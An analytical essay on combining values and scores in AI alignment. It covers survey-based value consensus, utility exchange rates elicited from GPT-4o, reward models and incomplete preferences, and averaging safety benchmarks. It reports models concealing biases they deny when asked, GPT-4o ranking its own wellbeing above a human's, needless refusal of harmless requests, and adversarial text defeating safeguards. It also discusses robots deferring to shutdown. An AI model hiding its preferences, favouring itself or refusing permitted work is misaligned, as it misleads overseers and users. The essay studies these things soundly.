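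So the p = 1 consensus is a median of means, and changing the spacing between the answers can reorder the countries and put a different one in the middle. Results from the World Values Survey, a partner of the European study that asks the same question about parents, illustrate how. Among people who gave an answer, 69% in Germany agreed or agreed strongly, according to the World Values Survey's *Homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples* (2023), compared with 56% in the survey's data for Australia. But slightly fewer people disagreed in Australia (18%) than in Germany (20%), because many more Australians chose "neither".

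Scores of 20, 19, 18, 1 and 0 for the five answers keep them in order but give Australia a higher average than Germany. Few people would defend those scores, so Germany's lead is fairly secure. The order of Croatia, Bulgaria and Montenegro is less secure, because their religious citizens lie within 0.04 of one another near the middle of the European list.

Recoding threatens the signs even more, because they depend on where zero lies. The divorce scale runs from 1 to 10, so zero falls at 5.5, which nobody can choose. A respondent who picks 5 to mean "in between" gets −0.11. The equal-weight consensus of religious citizens at p = 1 is 0.013, or about 5.6 on the original scale. Lera-Leri and colleagues conclude from such figures that Europeans slightly accept divorce.

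Many others also average survey answers, including QoG Data Finder, a data service at the University of Gothenburg that turns questions from both surveys into country averages. A simple alternative is to report the percentage of people who give certain answers. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexual couples are as good parents* (2025) does this for those who agree or strongly agree. This method requires choosing where to divide the answers, but the spacing between them makes no difference. The median of such shares across countries would stay the same under any recoding that kept the answers in order. Lera-Leri and colleagues used a share of this kind for religion but not for the other two questions.

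### What the religion question measures

The share of citizens who call religion important is sound as a figure, but it poorly measures how much religiosity outweighs permissiveness, because the question doesn't mention permissiveness and someone can care about both. Iceland's religious citizens are more favourable to same-sex parents and divorce than Hungary's non-religious citizens, yet the method counts those Icelanders entirely for religiosity and those Hungarians entirely for permissiveness.

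A share also measures how many people hold a view, not how strongly they hold it. If 80% of people in one country find religion fairly important, and 60% in another would give up almost anything for it, the first country is scored as having the stronger preference for religion. Lera-Leri and colleagues define 0.5 as indifference between the two values, but Russia's 0.51 reflects a divided country, where about half of people call religion important and the other half do not.

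Similar doubts apply to the judgements. Under the 2022 definition, a positive number means that an action promotes a value, so Iceland's 0.54 would mean that same-sex parenting promotes religiosity. The survey showed only that religious Icelanders tend to approve of same-sex parenting.

### Combining people and combining values

The method finds a middle position among the countries one column at a time, so it never weighs religiosity against permissiveness. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore don't need the exchange rate between values that the hospital lacked when it averaged privacy and security. Their consensus is a set of figures that they never reduce to an alignment score.

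They do need comparisons between countries. For p = 2 and above, a gap of 0.2 must count the same in Georgia as in Sweden, and the same at the end of a scale as in the middle. If Swedes use the top of a ten-point scale more freely than Georgians do, some of the distance between the two countries comes from how they fill in questionnaires.

To choose between actions, somebody would still have to combine the values, and a weighted sum would be the obvious way. For Germany's judgement on same-sex parents this gives

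0.36 × 0.20 + 0.64 × 0.42 = 0.34.

The weights are the shares of religious and non-religious Germans, and the judgements are those groups' average answers, so 0.34 is just the average answer of all Germans. The sum looks like a trade-off between religiosity and permissiveness, but it would be the same however Germans weighed the two values, even if they had no common unit for them.

### One consensus or several

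Marc Serramia, one of the original authors, later criticized the method. In *Finding our common moral values*, Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025) object that nobody has properly studied its formal properties, and that a consensus about what a value means may match nobody's view. In their example, two people both put security first, but one wants widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. The consensus will rank security first but may interpret it in a way neither accepts.

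This objection is serious in principle, but it applies only partly to the European data. With equal weights and p = 1, the five consensus figures are all within 0.07 of Hungary's, so the result resembles the values of at least one country, though not those of Iceland or Georgia.

Abia and colleagues suggest leaving out any value that people interpret too differently and accepting an incomplete consensus, or splitting the value, for example into public security and private security. They also propose "minimal decision divergence", choosing the value system whose ranking of actions is as close as possible to the rankings that people's own value systems produce. This would at least compare how the systems rank actions, which is what matters in the end, and if the rankings are ordinal it could avoid treating survey answers as quantities. They have only proposed this method, and they expect it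 to work best when there are few actions to rank.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues follow another suggestion and allow several consensuses. Each country has a limit on how far an agreement may be from its own position. Countries within each other's limits are linked and move step by step toward the countries they are linked to, while also being pulled back toward their original positions. Links break when the gap becomes too large, and the countries that remain connected form a group with its own value system. These groups can differ in both their weights and their interpretations of each value, whereas the groups in the earlier work by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues differed only in their weights.

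| Limit, from the distances between pairs of countries | Groups | Average distance between members' judgements |
|---|---|---|
| first quartile | 11 | 0.10 |
| median | 2 | 0.52 |
| third quartile | 1 | 0.84 |

With two groups, one is mainly Eastern European countries, together with Italy and Portugal, and the other is mainly Western European countries. This is a more believable picture of Europe than a single point between them, but the number of groups depends on the limits, and no country chose its own. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report better results for individual countries than the single consensus gave, which is unsurprising because a smaller group's consensus can nearly always be closer to its members. With one country per group, the distance between country and consensus would be zero.

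Their version also gives the religion question a new job. The share of religious citizens becomes the weight of religiosity, and a country's loss from an agreed judgement is

((agreed figure − country's figure) ÷ (1 − weight of the value))².

It is reasonable to want a country to resist changes more strongly on values it cares about. But for judgements under religiosity, the method divides Georgia's distance by 0.06 and Czechia's by 0.78. Squaring then gives Georgia 169 times as much influence as Czechia if the two are in the same group.

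This distorts the published results. The eastern group's agreed judgement on divorce under religiosity is −0.37. The plain average across the 17 countries where most people call religion important is −0.16, but applying the formula to those countries gives −0.36, with Georgia accounting for about half of the total weight. The method was meant to prevent one consensus from representing everybody, but on this question Georgia's view largely determines the result for much of Eastern Europe.

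Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues also write that the group more aligned with religiosity judges same-sex parents and divorce more favourably. They have probably swapped the two groups' labels, because the 2022 country figures show the opposite.

Grouping countries requires a comparison that the 2022 method mostly avoided. The program combines two countries' differences on same-sex parents and on divorce into one distance to decide whether they are close. One step counts as 0.5 on the five-point scale and about 0.22 on the ten-point scale, so the groups depend on treating the ends of the two scales as equally far apart.

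They also returned to Súdwest-Fryslân, this time with 876 participants. With the median limit, the program found eight groups. One group ranked becoming a sustainable energy provider for the whole of the Netherlands first, and another ranked it last. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could offer different policies in different areas if like-minded people live near each other. That might work for rooftop solar panels, but it won't work for deciding whether to supply the rest of the country, because the municipality has to make a single decision for everybody.

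## Exchange rates read from a language model's choices

The European consensus started from people's survey answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead asked language models only to choose between pairs of outcomes. From those choices they computed one scale for everything from a coffee mug to an asteroid strike, which gave them exchange rates like the one the hospital lacked between privacy and security. They found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

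### From choices to one scale

The researchers showed 23 models pairs of outcomes, labelled A and B, asked which "implied state of the world" each model would prefer, and told it to reply with only the letter. The 500 outcomes include "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order, because models sometimes favour a letter whatever it stands for. If a model picks the kayak 16 times out of 20, its preference for the kayak is 80%.

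The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the program asks about roughly 9,000 of them. It starts with random pairs and then concentrates on outcomes that have had few comparisons and whose scores look close. To turn the answers into scores, Mazeika and colleagues use a Thurstonian model, a relative of the Bradley-Terry model that Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used. It treats a choice as if the language model drew a utility for each outcome from a bell curve and picked the higher one. Each curve has an average μ and a spread σ, and

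P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Unlike Bradley-Terry, this model lets some outcomes be noisier than others.

In the version of the paper for the NeurIPS conference, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues compare GPT-4o with a program that answers at random.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 90.3% | 58.7% |
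| New choices that the fitted scale predicts | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Sets of three outcomes that form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

Confidence is the share of answers that go to whichever outcome the model picks more often. Random answers score 58.7% instead of 50% because 20 coin tosses rarely split exactly evenly. A cycle means that the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. (The paper gives the last row as logarithms. It also puts the rate below 1% for the largest models, which does not hold for GPT-4o.)

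GPT-4o does not answer at random, since one scale predicts most of its choices. The same analysis gives better results for larger models than for smaller ones.

### Ten lives for one

For the exchange rates, each outcome is a number of units of some good, such as lives in a particular country. Mazeika and colleagues fit a curve for each good:

U(N units) = a × ln(N) + b.

Each doubling of N then adds the same amount of utility. If two goods have the same slope a, one unit of the first is worth

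exp((b₁ − b₂) ÷ a)

units of the second.

An exchange rate of this kind is better founded than the hospital's average. It is the point where two quantities are equal in value, and they stay equal under any relabelling of the scale that preserves order, so the rate makes sense even on an ordinal scale. But it requires that some number of American lives be exactly as good as one Japanese life.

The formula also shows that the rate depends on both how much the model favours one country regardless of numbers (b₁ − b₂) and how strongly its choices respond to numbers (a). Halving a squares the rate, so ten to one becomes a hundred to one if b₁ − b₂ stays the same. A model whose choices respond weakly to numbers will therefore have extreme exchange rates even if it only slightly favours one country. The paper reports only the fitted rates, but it would help to know how often GPT-4o picked one Japanese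 life over nine American ones.

It also leaves out any good whose curve fits badly. This is reasonable, because a badly fitting curve can't supply a rate, but it means the published rates cover only the goods for which the method appeared to work.

GPT-4o's exchange rate between the lives of Christians and atheists was also about ten to one, in favour of atheists. In its answers, it ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked directly, and they regard the exchange rates as "deeply ingrained biases" that only many comparisons can expose.

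### What a forced choice records

Mazeika and colleagues accept that an agent might fail to rank some pairs of options, and they call these missing rankings "preferential gaps". But an answer restricted to "A" or "B" cannot show such a gap.

"Utility Engineering" treats rising confidence as a sign that preferences are becoming more complete, which doesn't fit the paper's own definition of completeness. That definition allows ties, so an agent that was indifferent among all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences and the lowest possible confidence. High confidence doesn't establish completeness either. Someone who thinks law and music are neither better nor worse than each other, nor equally good, but who always takes the higher salary when pressed, will answer every question about the two careers with full confidence.

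If a person can't rank two options but habitually picks the same one, the data will show a strong preference. If their picks vary, the data will show a near-even split, which looks like they value the options equally.

Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, presenting the options in both orders. It answered "A" each time, which averages to an even split. It chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. They conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always picking A. Across many models, they also found that averaging over the two orders made the fitted scale better at predicting choices.

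Averaging the answers over both orders makes sense, because a habit of answering "A" is not evidence of how the model values a car. But averaging would improve the fit just as well whether the model valued the two outcomes equally or had no ranking of them. The small-improvement test can distinguish these possibilities. If GPT-4o still answers "A" in both orders when the money is raised to $3,100, the money and the car were not equally good.

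The published example can't settle this, because it tests no sums between $1,000 and $3,000 or between $3,000 and $10,000. GPT-4o might have an exact price for the car, or it might switch to "always A" for every sum between $1,500 and $8,000. In the second case, the car has no dollar price, only a range of sums that GPT-4o ranks neither above nor below it. One Japanese life might likewise correspond to a wide range of American lives that includes ten.

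One might expect the fitted model to expose such gaps, since no set of scores can represent Raz's judgments about law and music. However, the Thurstonian model can come close by giving music a very wide spread. These numbers are invented to show how:

| Career | Average utility μ | Spread σ |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 0 | 0.1 |
| Music | 0.5 | 5 |
| Better-paid law | 1 | 0.1 |

With these settings, better-paid law beats law nearly every time. Music beats law 54% of the time, and better-paid law beats music 54% of the time. Someone who shared Raz's judgments and tossed a coin for the two pairs involving music would produce almost the same data. Yet the averages rank music above law and below better-paid law.

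A 92% success rate is also compatible with many unranked pairs. Most random pairs of outcomes are easy to rank, such as a ceramic mug and the discovery of a new particle. If a tenth of all pairs are unranked, a scale that predicts those no better than a coin toss but gets 97% of the rest right will still be right about 92% of the time.

### Adding a neutral answer

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave GPT-4o the option of not choosing. They asked it to compare saving one person from one country with saving one person from another, for every pair of the 11 countries in the exchange-rate analysis. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated everything three times. In one version, GPT-4o answered on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The other version removed the middle answer.

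GPT-4o chose the neutral answer in 100% of the comparisons when that answer was available, so every country got the same score. Some countries again scored higher than others without it.

Khan and colleagues set one life against one life in every question, so they did not measure an exchange rate and their results do not show that it moved from 10:1 to 1:1. "No preference" could mean that the two lives were equally good, which would make the rate 1:1, or that GPT-4o would not rank human lives at all, in which case there is no rate. A question about two lives in one country against one life in another, with the neutral answer still available, would help to separate these readings, because choosing the two lives would fit equality and another "No preference" would not.

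Mazeika and colleagues can reasonably reply that they already knew GPT-4o may deny favouring any country, and that a neutral answer gives it another opportunity to do so. An employer can sincerely report having no preference between men and women and still hire the man in most close cases. Forced choices can reveal such a bias, and the results without the neutral answer suggest that GPT-4o has one. But a tendency to favour one country when the numbers are equal is much weaker than a tendency to give up nine lives for one, and only the fitted curves support the stronger claim.

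Khan and colleagues conclude that the outputs of language models are "largely constructed responses" to the method of asking. Their evidence on lives in different countries comes from one model and one question. Their evidence from an opinion survey is broader. They reversed the order of the answers or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. Across five models, these changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

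Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities were much more stable. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the question, renamed the options and inserted long passages of code. The resulting utilities correlated strongly with the originals for both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. But every variant still required the model to choose one of two answers, so these tests can't show what would happen if it could decline to rank a pair.

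Other work suggests that the effect of wording depends on the task and the model. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats an earlier study of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several. It tested four versions of the prompt and found effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) tested five versions of each prompt and found that wording had a moderate effect on the values models reported holding and hardly any on their decisions in concrete situations.

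*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) comes closer to measuring exchange rates, using choices between hotel rooms to infer how much money a model would give up for features such as a higher floor. When the wording changed, the implied prices stayed fairly stable for Gemini-3.1-Pro, a newer model from Google, and varied more for GPT-4o. This is mild evidence that newer models have steadier exchange rates. But hotel rooms, unlike lives, have market prices, so the result doesn't show whether a 2026 model would still trade ten American lives for one Japanese life.

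### Reward models

The "chosen" and "rejected" labels in alignment datasets also record forced choices. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that this procedure assumes a single best answer always exists, because the person labeling the answers cannot report that two of them are incomparable.

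In an invented example of what can go wrong, someone asks for an opinion on their novel, and annotators compare a kind reply with a frank one. They find neither better, so their picks split evenly and the two replies get the same score. The annotators then compare the frank reply with a copy that has a typo fixed, and 95% pick the corrected copy. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this puts the corrected copy 3 points ahead of both other replies, so the reward model predicts that 95% of people would choose it over the kind reply. But if the annotators really consider kindness and frankness unranked here, their picks will still split evenly after the typo is fixed.

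Collecting the missing comparison only partly helps. If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores still predict that 66% will prefer the corrected frank reply to the kind one, and that only 79% will prefer it to the uncorrected copy, when the true figure is 95%. Since training favours the reply with the highest score, a typing error can determine whether it favours kindness or frankness.

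Benavoli and colleagues have a different worry, which concerns whether an AI system will let people overrule it. They build on the assistance game, in which a robot tries to serve a person's preferences but has to learn them from the person's choices. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the person, who may then let it proceed or switch it off. Their argument has four steps:

1. If the person is fully rational, the robot always does best to defer.
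2. If the person is only boundedly rational, the robot will keep deferring only if it takes account of its own uncertainty about what the person wants.
3. A person who has to choose between incomparable options may pick one today and the other tomorrow. To a robot that assumes complete preferences, this looks like a failure of rationality.
4. So the robot should not assume that the person's preferences are complete.

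The third step is the most useful because it explains how a sensible person can look unreliable when the form has no suitable answer. It applies only to people who vary their picks. Someone who can't rank two options but always picks the same one will look perfectly rational, and the robot will learn a preference that the person doesn't have. A defender of complete preferences could object to the fourth step, because the robot could treat the reversals as noise around a tie and still be uncertain enough to defer. This works until somebody slightly improves one option, when the robot will wrongly predict that the person will start choosing it consistently.

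The "non-Archimedean utilities" in the title are meant for a case where an exchange rate would be dangerous. Benavoli and colleagues want an instruction to shut down to outweigh any amount of success at the robot's other tasks. The hospital could give privacy that kind of priority with the formula 11 × privacy + security, but only because security ratings stopped at 10. If the value of the other tasks has no upper limit, no weight is large enough. They therefore compare options first by whether they obey the instruction, and consider the other tasks only to break ties. Such a robot can rank all its options, but no amount of useful work would make it choose one that obeys less.

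### Several priorities in one person

Benavoli and colleagues start from options that a person finds incomparable, and Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, try to explain where such difficulties come from. They imagine someone helping to design an automated rule, such as one that decides whom a runaway trolley should spare. The person has several priorities, including saving as many people as possible, protecting family, and not letting harm fall disproportionately on one group. Each priority ranks all the possible rules completely, but the priorities may not combine into one overall ranking.

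The person then faces questions about single cases, and Flanigan and Si distinguish two reasons why an answer might not come easily. One is conflict, where strong priorities favor opposite answers, as in a choice between the person's mother and 1,000 strangers. The other is indifference, where no priority gives a reason either way, as in a choice between an old sandwich and a plastic bag. Forced choices can split evenly in both cases, but in a conflict either answer sacrifices something very important to the person.

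Flanigan and Si's point about the data holds whether or not one outcome is better in a case of conflict, and they do not claim that neither is. Regan could accept their point and still say that there is a right answer about the mother and the 1,000 strangers, but that the person can't find it.

They also prove that some priorities cannot be detected from answers about single cases. In a simple example, which is not theirs, the rule must spare either a member of group G or a member of group H in each of two accidents.

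| Rule | First accident | Second accident | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spare G | spare G | no |
| 2 | spare G | spare H | yes |
| 3 | spare H | spare G | yes |
| 4 | spare H | spare H | no |

Ann cares only about equal treatment, so she prefers the second and third rules. Bob doesn't care who is spared. If someone asks Ann about one accident alone, she has no reason to favour either group, because the right answer depends on what happens in the other accident. Her answers will look exactly like Bob's, however many times anyone asks. Yet only Ann would object to a rule that always spares G.

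Flanigan and Si show that this remains true for the priorities that depend most strongly on other cases, even if the researchers know in advance that such priorities might exist. They also show that models like Bradley-Terry correspond exactly to the special case in which every priority can be applied to one case at a time and all the reasons reduce to a single difference in scores. In the comparison of countries, too, someone who answers "No preference" every time might still object to a policy that always saves the Japanese person, and more questions about pairs of lives would not reveal the objection.

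A neutral answer can help more with conflict and indifference. In simulations, Flanigan and Si let their artificial respondents settle hard cases in ways the learning program did not account for, such as following one priority or picking at random. The program then learned much less accurately by some measures and slightly less by others. When respondents could answer "undecided", the program needed considerably fewer questions, even if that one answer covered both conflict and indifference. This is plausible, because "undecided" identifies a hard case, while a forced answer may be no more informative than a coin toss. Real people might also choose "undecided" to avoid thinking, which would reduce the benefit.

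### Whether a good fit shows a common scale

Mazeika and colleagues argue that a single scale would not predict the choices so well if the choices had no common scale behind them. Random answers almost never fit a single scale across hundreds of outcomes. This is a good argument against randomness, but a format that forces a choice can also make people answer consistently. A judge who has to rule in every case may develop stable habits for the hard ones, and a clerk could learn to predict the rulings from a single score, even if the judge believed that in some of those cases neither side had the better claim.

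Mazeika and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on fit alone. In larger models, the utility of a gamble comes closer to the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If this held exactly, the utility of a 50% chance of $100 would be halfway between the utilities of $100 and nothing. Differences on the scale would then have a meaning beyond the amount of noise in the answers. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the painting with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The researchers could also estimate utilities from the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

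All this makes it likely that the scale reflects something about the larger models and not just a quirk of the prompt. But the questions about gambles offered the same two answers as the other questions, and the museum question also required the model to choose one painting. The estimates from activations were trained to reproduce the forced choices, so they include whatever the format added.

A better test would take two options near a tie, such as $3,000 and a car with an empty tank, and improve both, to $3,100 and the same car with a full tank. If GPT-4o's preferences lie on a common scale and the original options are really tied, $3,100 should usually beat the car with the empty tank, and the car with the full tank should usually beat $3,000. If the money and the car are unranked, each improved option will reliably beat its own original, but every comparison between money and a car will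 still split evenly.

The Thurstonian model can't reproduce the second pattern with any choice of averages and spreads. Each improvement wins reliably only if the noise is small compared with the gap it creates. If the fuel creates the larger gap, for example, a sum of money can't be close to both the car with an empty tank and the car with a full one, so it must clearly beat the first or clearly lose to the second. The wide spread that hid the problem for law and music can't hide it here, because it would make the fuel comparison noisy too.

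The same test would work for comparing one or two Japanese lives with ten or twenty American ones, ideally with "equally good" and "neither is better, but they are not equal" offered as separate answers. If doubling the number of lives on either side reliably made the model prefer that side, the ten-to-one rate would be much more credible.

Even if the second pattern appeared, one could still defend a common scale by arguing that the two cars' utilities share the same noise. GPT-4o could be uncertain what any car is worth but certain that fuel adds to it, which is close to Regan's view of the two careers. Researchers have little hope of checking this in people, but they can look inside a language model. If the noise is shared, estimates of the two cars' utilities from the model's activations should rise and fall together as the wording changes, and should predict whether the model chooses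 the car or the money.

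## An average over safety benchmarks for language models

Mazeika and colleagues inferred a scale from GPT-4o's choices. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard instead averages scores from five safety benchmarks into one alignment score, much as the hospital averaged privacy and security. Each benchmark grades a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts.

Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) launched the *HELM Safety* leaderboard with results for 24 models. They wanted a standard set of tests because developers mostly reported results on tests they had chosen themselves. They cite a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used on leading models by March 2024.

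| Test | Prompts in 2024 | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 321 harmful requests | giving no harmful help |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 blunt and obviously harmful requests | giving no harmful help |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 attempts by testers to draw out harmful replies | giving no harmful help |
| BBQ | 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social groups | choosing the answer the text supports over the stereotype |
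| XSTest | 450 prompts, some harmful and some that only sound harmful | refusing the first kind and helping with the second |

The BBQ score is the share of correct answers. For the other four benchmarks, two language models rate each reply, and the score is the mean of their ratings. Every score runs from 0 to 1, and the composite is the unweighted mean of the five.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, copied the results of the October 2025 edition of HELM Safety into *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025). Newer models have since replaced all six models in its table. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tests, uses a later edition with 81 models.

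| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | AnthropicRedTeam | BBQ | XSTest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
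| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.84 |

### Why the tests conflict

A model can do well on the first three tests by refusing everything. XSTest checks for this with harmless prompts, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a Docker process (a running program). If a developer makes a model more cautious without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, its HarmBench score will rise and its score on XSTest's harmless prompts will fall.

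However, the average penalizes needless refusal only slightly. Suppose a program refused every request in the four open-ended tests, matched GPT-5 on BBQ, and scored 0.4 on XSTest for the prompts it was right to refuse. Its average would be (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.97 + 0.4) ÷ 5 = 0.874, higher than those of DeepSeek R1 and Grok-4, even though the program would be nearly useless.

The evidence on how often real models face this trade-off is mixed. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared four models on Chinese safety questions. The two with the fewest unsafe answers (11.06% and 12.91%) also refused harmless questions substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3.2 did. But *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation across 21 models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.032). One of those models, Airavata, refused 40.70% of harmless requests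 and still complied with 11.70% of harmful ones.

These findings are compatible. Changing a model's threshold for refusing trades wrongly refused harmless requests against wrongly answered harmful ones, but a model that recognises harm better can make fewer errors of both kinds. The tests therefore conflict when a developer tunes a given model, and the trade-off between them is not fixed for all developers.

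### Two models at 0.91

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick have the same published average. Llama does slightly better on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, and Gemini does better on the other three. Averaging the rounded benchmark scores to one more decimal place gives 0.914 for Gemini and 0.906 for Llama. Llama would have the higher average if HarmBench had more than about 56% of the weight and the other four tests shared the rest equally.

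Even with equal weights, HarmBench has most of the influence on the average, because the models' scores differ far more on it than on any of the other four tests. GPT-5's average is 0.144 higher than Grok-4's, and HarmBench alone accounts for 0.116 of that. XSTest scores are so close together that they change the gap between any two models' averages by at most 0.008. Ranking the six models by HarmBench alone would change the order only by swapping Gemini and Llama.

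A common remedy is to rescale each test so that the best model in the comparison gets 1 and the worst gets 0. Gemini then averages 0.71 and Llama 0.46, so a near-tie becomes a wide gap, though the six models stay in the same order. However, the six models' scores on SimpleSafetyTests differ by at most 0.08, about eight prompts out of 100, and rescaling makes that difference count as much as the 0.58 between GPT-5 and Grok-4 on HarmBench.

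The order is less stable when the profiles differ more. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, publishes two figures for each model on its FORTRESS benchmark and doesn't average them. One measures harmful content in replies to adversarial prompts, and the other is the percentage of 500 harmless prompts that the model refuses. Lower is better for both. The last two columns below, which are not from Scale Labs, show the average of the two figures, first after subtracting each from 100 and then after rescaling each to the range of these three models.

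| Model | Harmful content | Needless refusals | Plain average | Stretched average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07 | 83.0 | 0.50 |
| o3-mini | 30.05 | 5.65 | 82.2 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 47.18 | 1.68 | 75.6 | 0.50 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini score nearly the same on the plain average, although o3-mini produced more than twice as much harmful content and Claude refused almost four times as many harmless requests. Stretching the scores puts o3-mini clearly ahead, as does raising the weight of needless refusals in the plain average from 50% to 53%.

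Exactly 50% would be hard to justify because the two figures measure different kinds of things. The harm figure averages how much of a checklist of harmful details each reply contains, so a reply can be 30% harmful, whereas a reply either counts as a refusal or doesn't.

The problem also remains without an average. Scale Labs ranks models by the harm figure, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for first place even though it refuses more than a fifth of the harmless prompts.

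### When a high score makes up for a severe failure

Grok-4 averages 0.84 across the safety benchmarks despite scoring 0.40 on HarmBench, because its high scores on the others make up for the low one. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, call this property compensatory and object to it in the weighted sums of rewards that developers use to train models. A reply that violates a safety or privacy rule can still get a good total if its reward for helpfulness is high enough. Someone who sees only the total can't tell whether the model followed the rule and was less useful or broke it to be useful.

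Compensation, where a gain on one value offsets a loss on another, can be reasonable. People may sensibly accept a little less privacy for much more security, and a rule against compensation would prevent such trades. Bao and colleagues' objection applies where some failures are too serious for anything else to offset.

How much a composite score can obscure a failure depends on its design. In training, a reward with no upper limit can offset any violation. On a leaderboard where scores are capped at 1, a model that scores 0 on one of five equally weighted tests can average at most 0.80. With fifty tests it could average 0.98, so adding tests to make a composite more thorough also reduces how much each failure lowers the average.

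Bao and colleagues assembled 91 prompts, each with a hidden difficulty, to show what ordinary scoring can miss. Researchers outlined 50 cases, three language models turned the outlines into prompts, and the researchers screened the prompts. In one, a clinic's compliance officer wants the fastest way to check whether a contractor's spreadsheet exposed a patient's home address. A good answer has to limit who searches the files and what they look at, but a quick and complete answer can look helpful without doing so. Four models gave 364 replies, and a language model judged whether each reply dealt with the difficulty. Only 13.7% did so fully, and 27.2% did so at least in part.

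The low figures reveal little about everyday use, because the prompts were designed as traps and Bao and colleagues present the set as a demonstration. Each reply also received only one automated judgment, although the researchers reviewed the judges' reasons. The pilot supports the claim that a reply can look acceptable and still fail on something important. It is weaker evidence that weighted sums cause such failures, because a model may not have noticed the privacy problem. Their case study of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has the same limitation. About 40% of its code in one set of experiments had security flaws, but that doesn't show that a reward for helpfulness had outweighed a penalty for insecurity.

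Their remedies are to report the values separately, show which options lie on the Pareto front, and enforce hard limits before optimizing anything else.

### Four ways to combine the scores

Alternatives to the arithmetic mean include the geometric mean, which is the fifth root of the five scores' product; the minimum, which is the worst score; and a pass mark, which every score must reach.

| Model | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum | At least 0.90 on every test |
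|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 0.97 | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.970 | 0.970 | 0.92 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.914 | 0.903 | 0.65 | no |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.66 | no |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.866 | 0.836 | 0.47 | no |
| Grok-4 | 0.838 | 0.797 | 0.40 | no |

The arithmetic mean assumes that a gain of 0.01 is worth the same on every test and at every level. That requires a shared unit, and the judges' ratings give reason to doubt that even a single test has a consistent one. According to Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*, HELM's scores keep the judges' intermediate ratings, so a partly harmful reply gets a number between 0 and 1. If the ratings are only ordinal, scoring the middle one as halfway is just a convention.

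The geometric mean counts equal percentage changes equally, so a rise from 0.40 to 0.44 is worth as much as one from 0.80 to 0.88. Like the product that Montes and Sierra used, it needs a meaningful zero instead of a shared unit. On these tests, zero could mean either no successes or no failures, and the choice can change the ranking. On the FORTRESS figures, the geometric means of the success rates are 82.9 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 81.2 for o3-mini and 72.1 for GPT-4o. The geometric means of the failure rates, where lower is better, are 16.5, 13.0 and 8.9 for the same models, which reverses the order. The arithmetic mean gives the same order for success rates and failure rates.

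Taking the minimum prevents a high score on one test from offsetting a low score on another, but it assumes that 0.66 on one test is worse than 0.93 on another. HarmBench is by far the hardest of the five, so for every model here except GPT-5 the minimum is the HarmBench score. That score also depends on how hard testers try to defeat a model's safeguards. When Kaiyom and colleagues added text automatically generated for that purpose, HarmBench scores fell by an average of 25.9%. GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 0.898 to 0.602 and GPT-4o mini from 0.849 to 0.765, which reversed their order.

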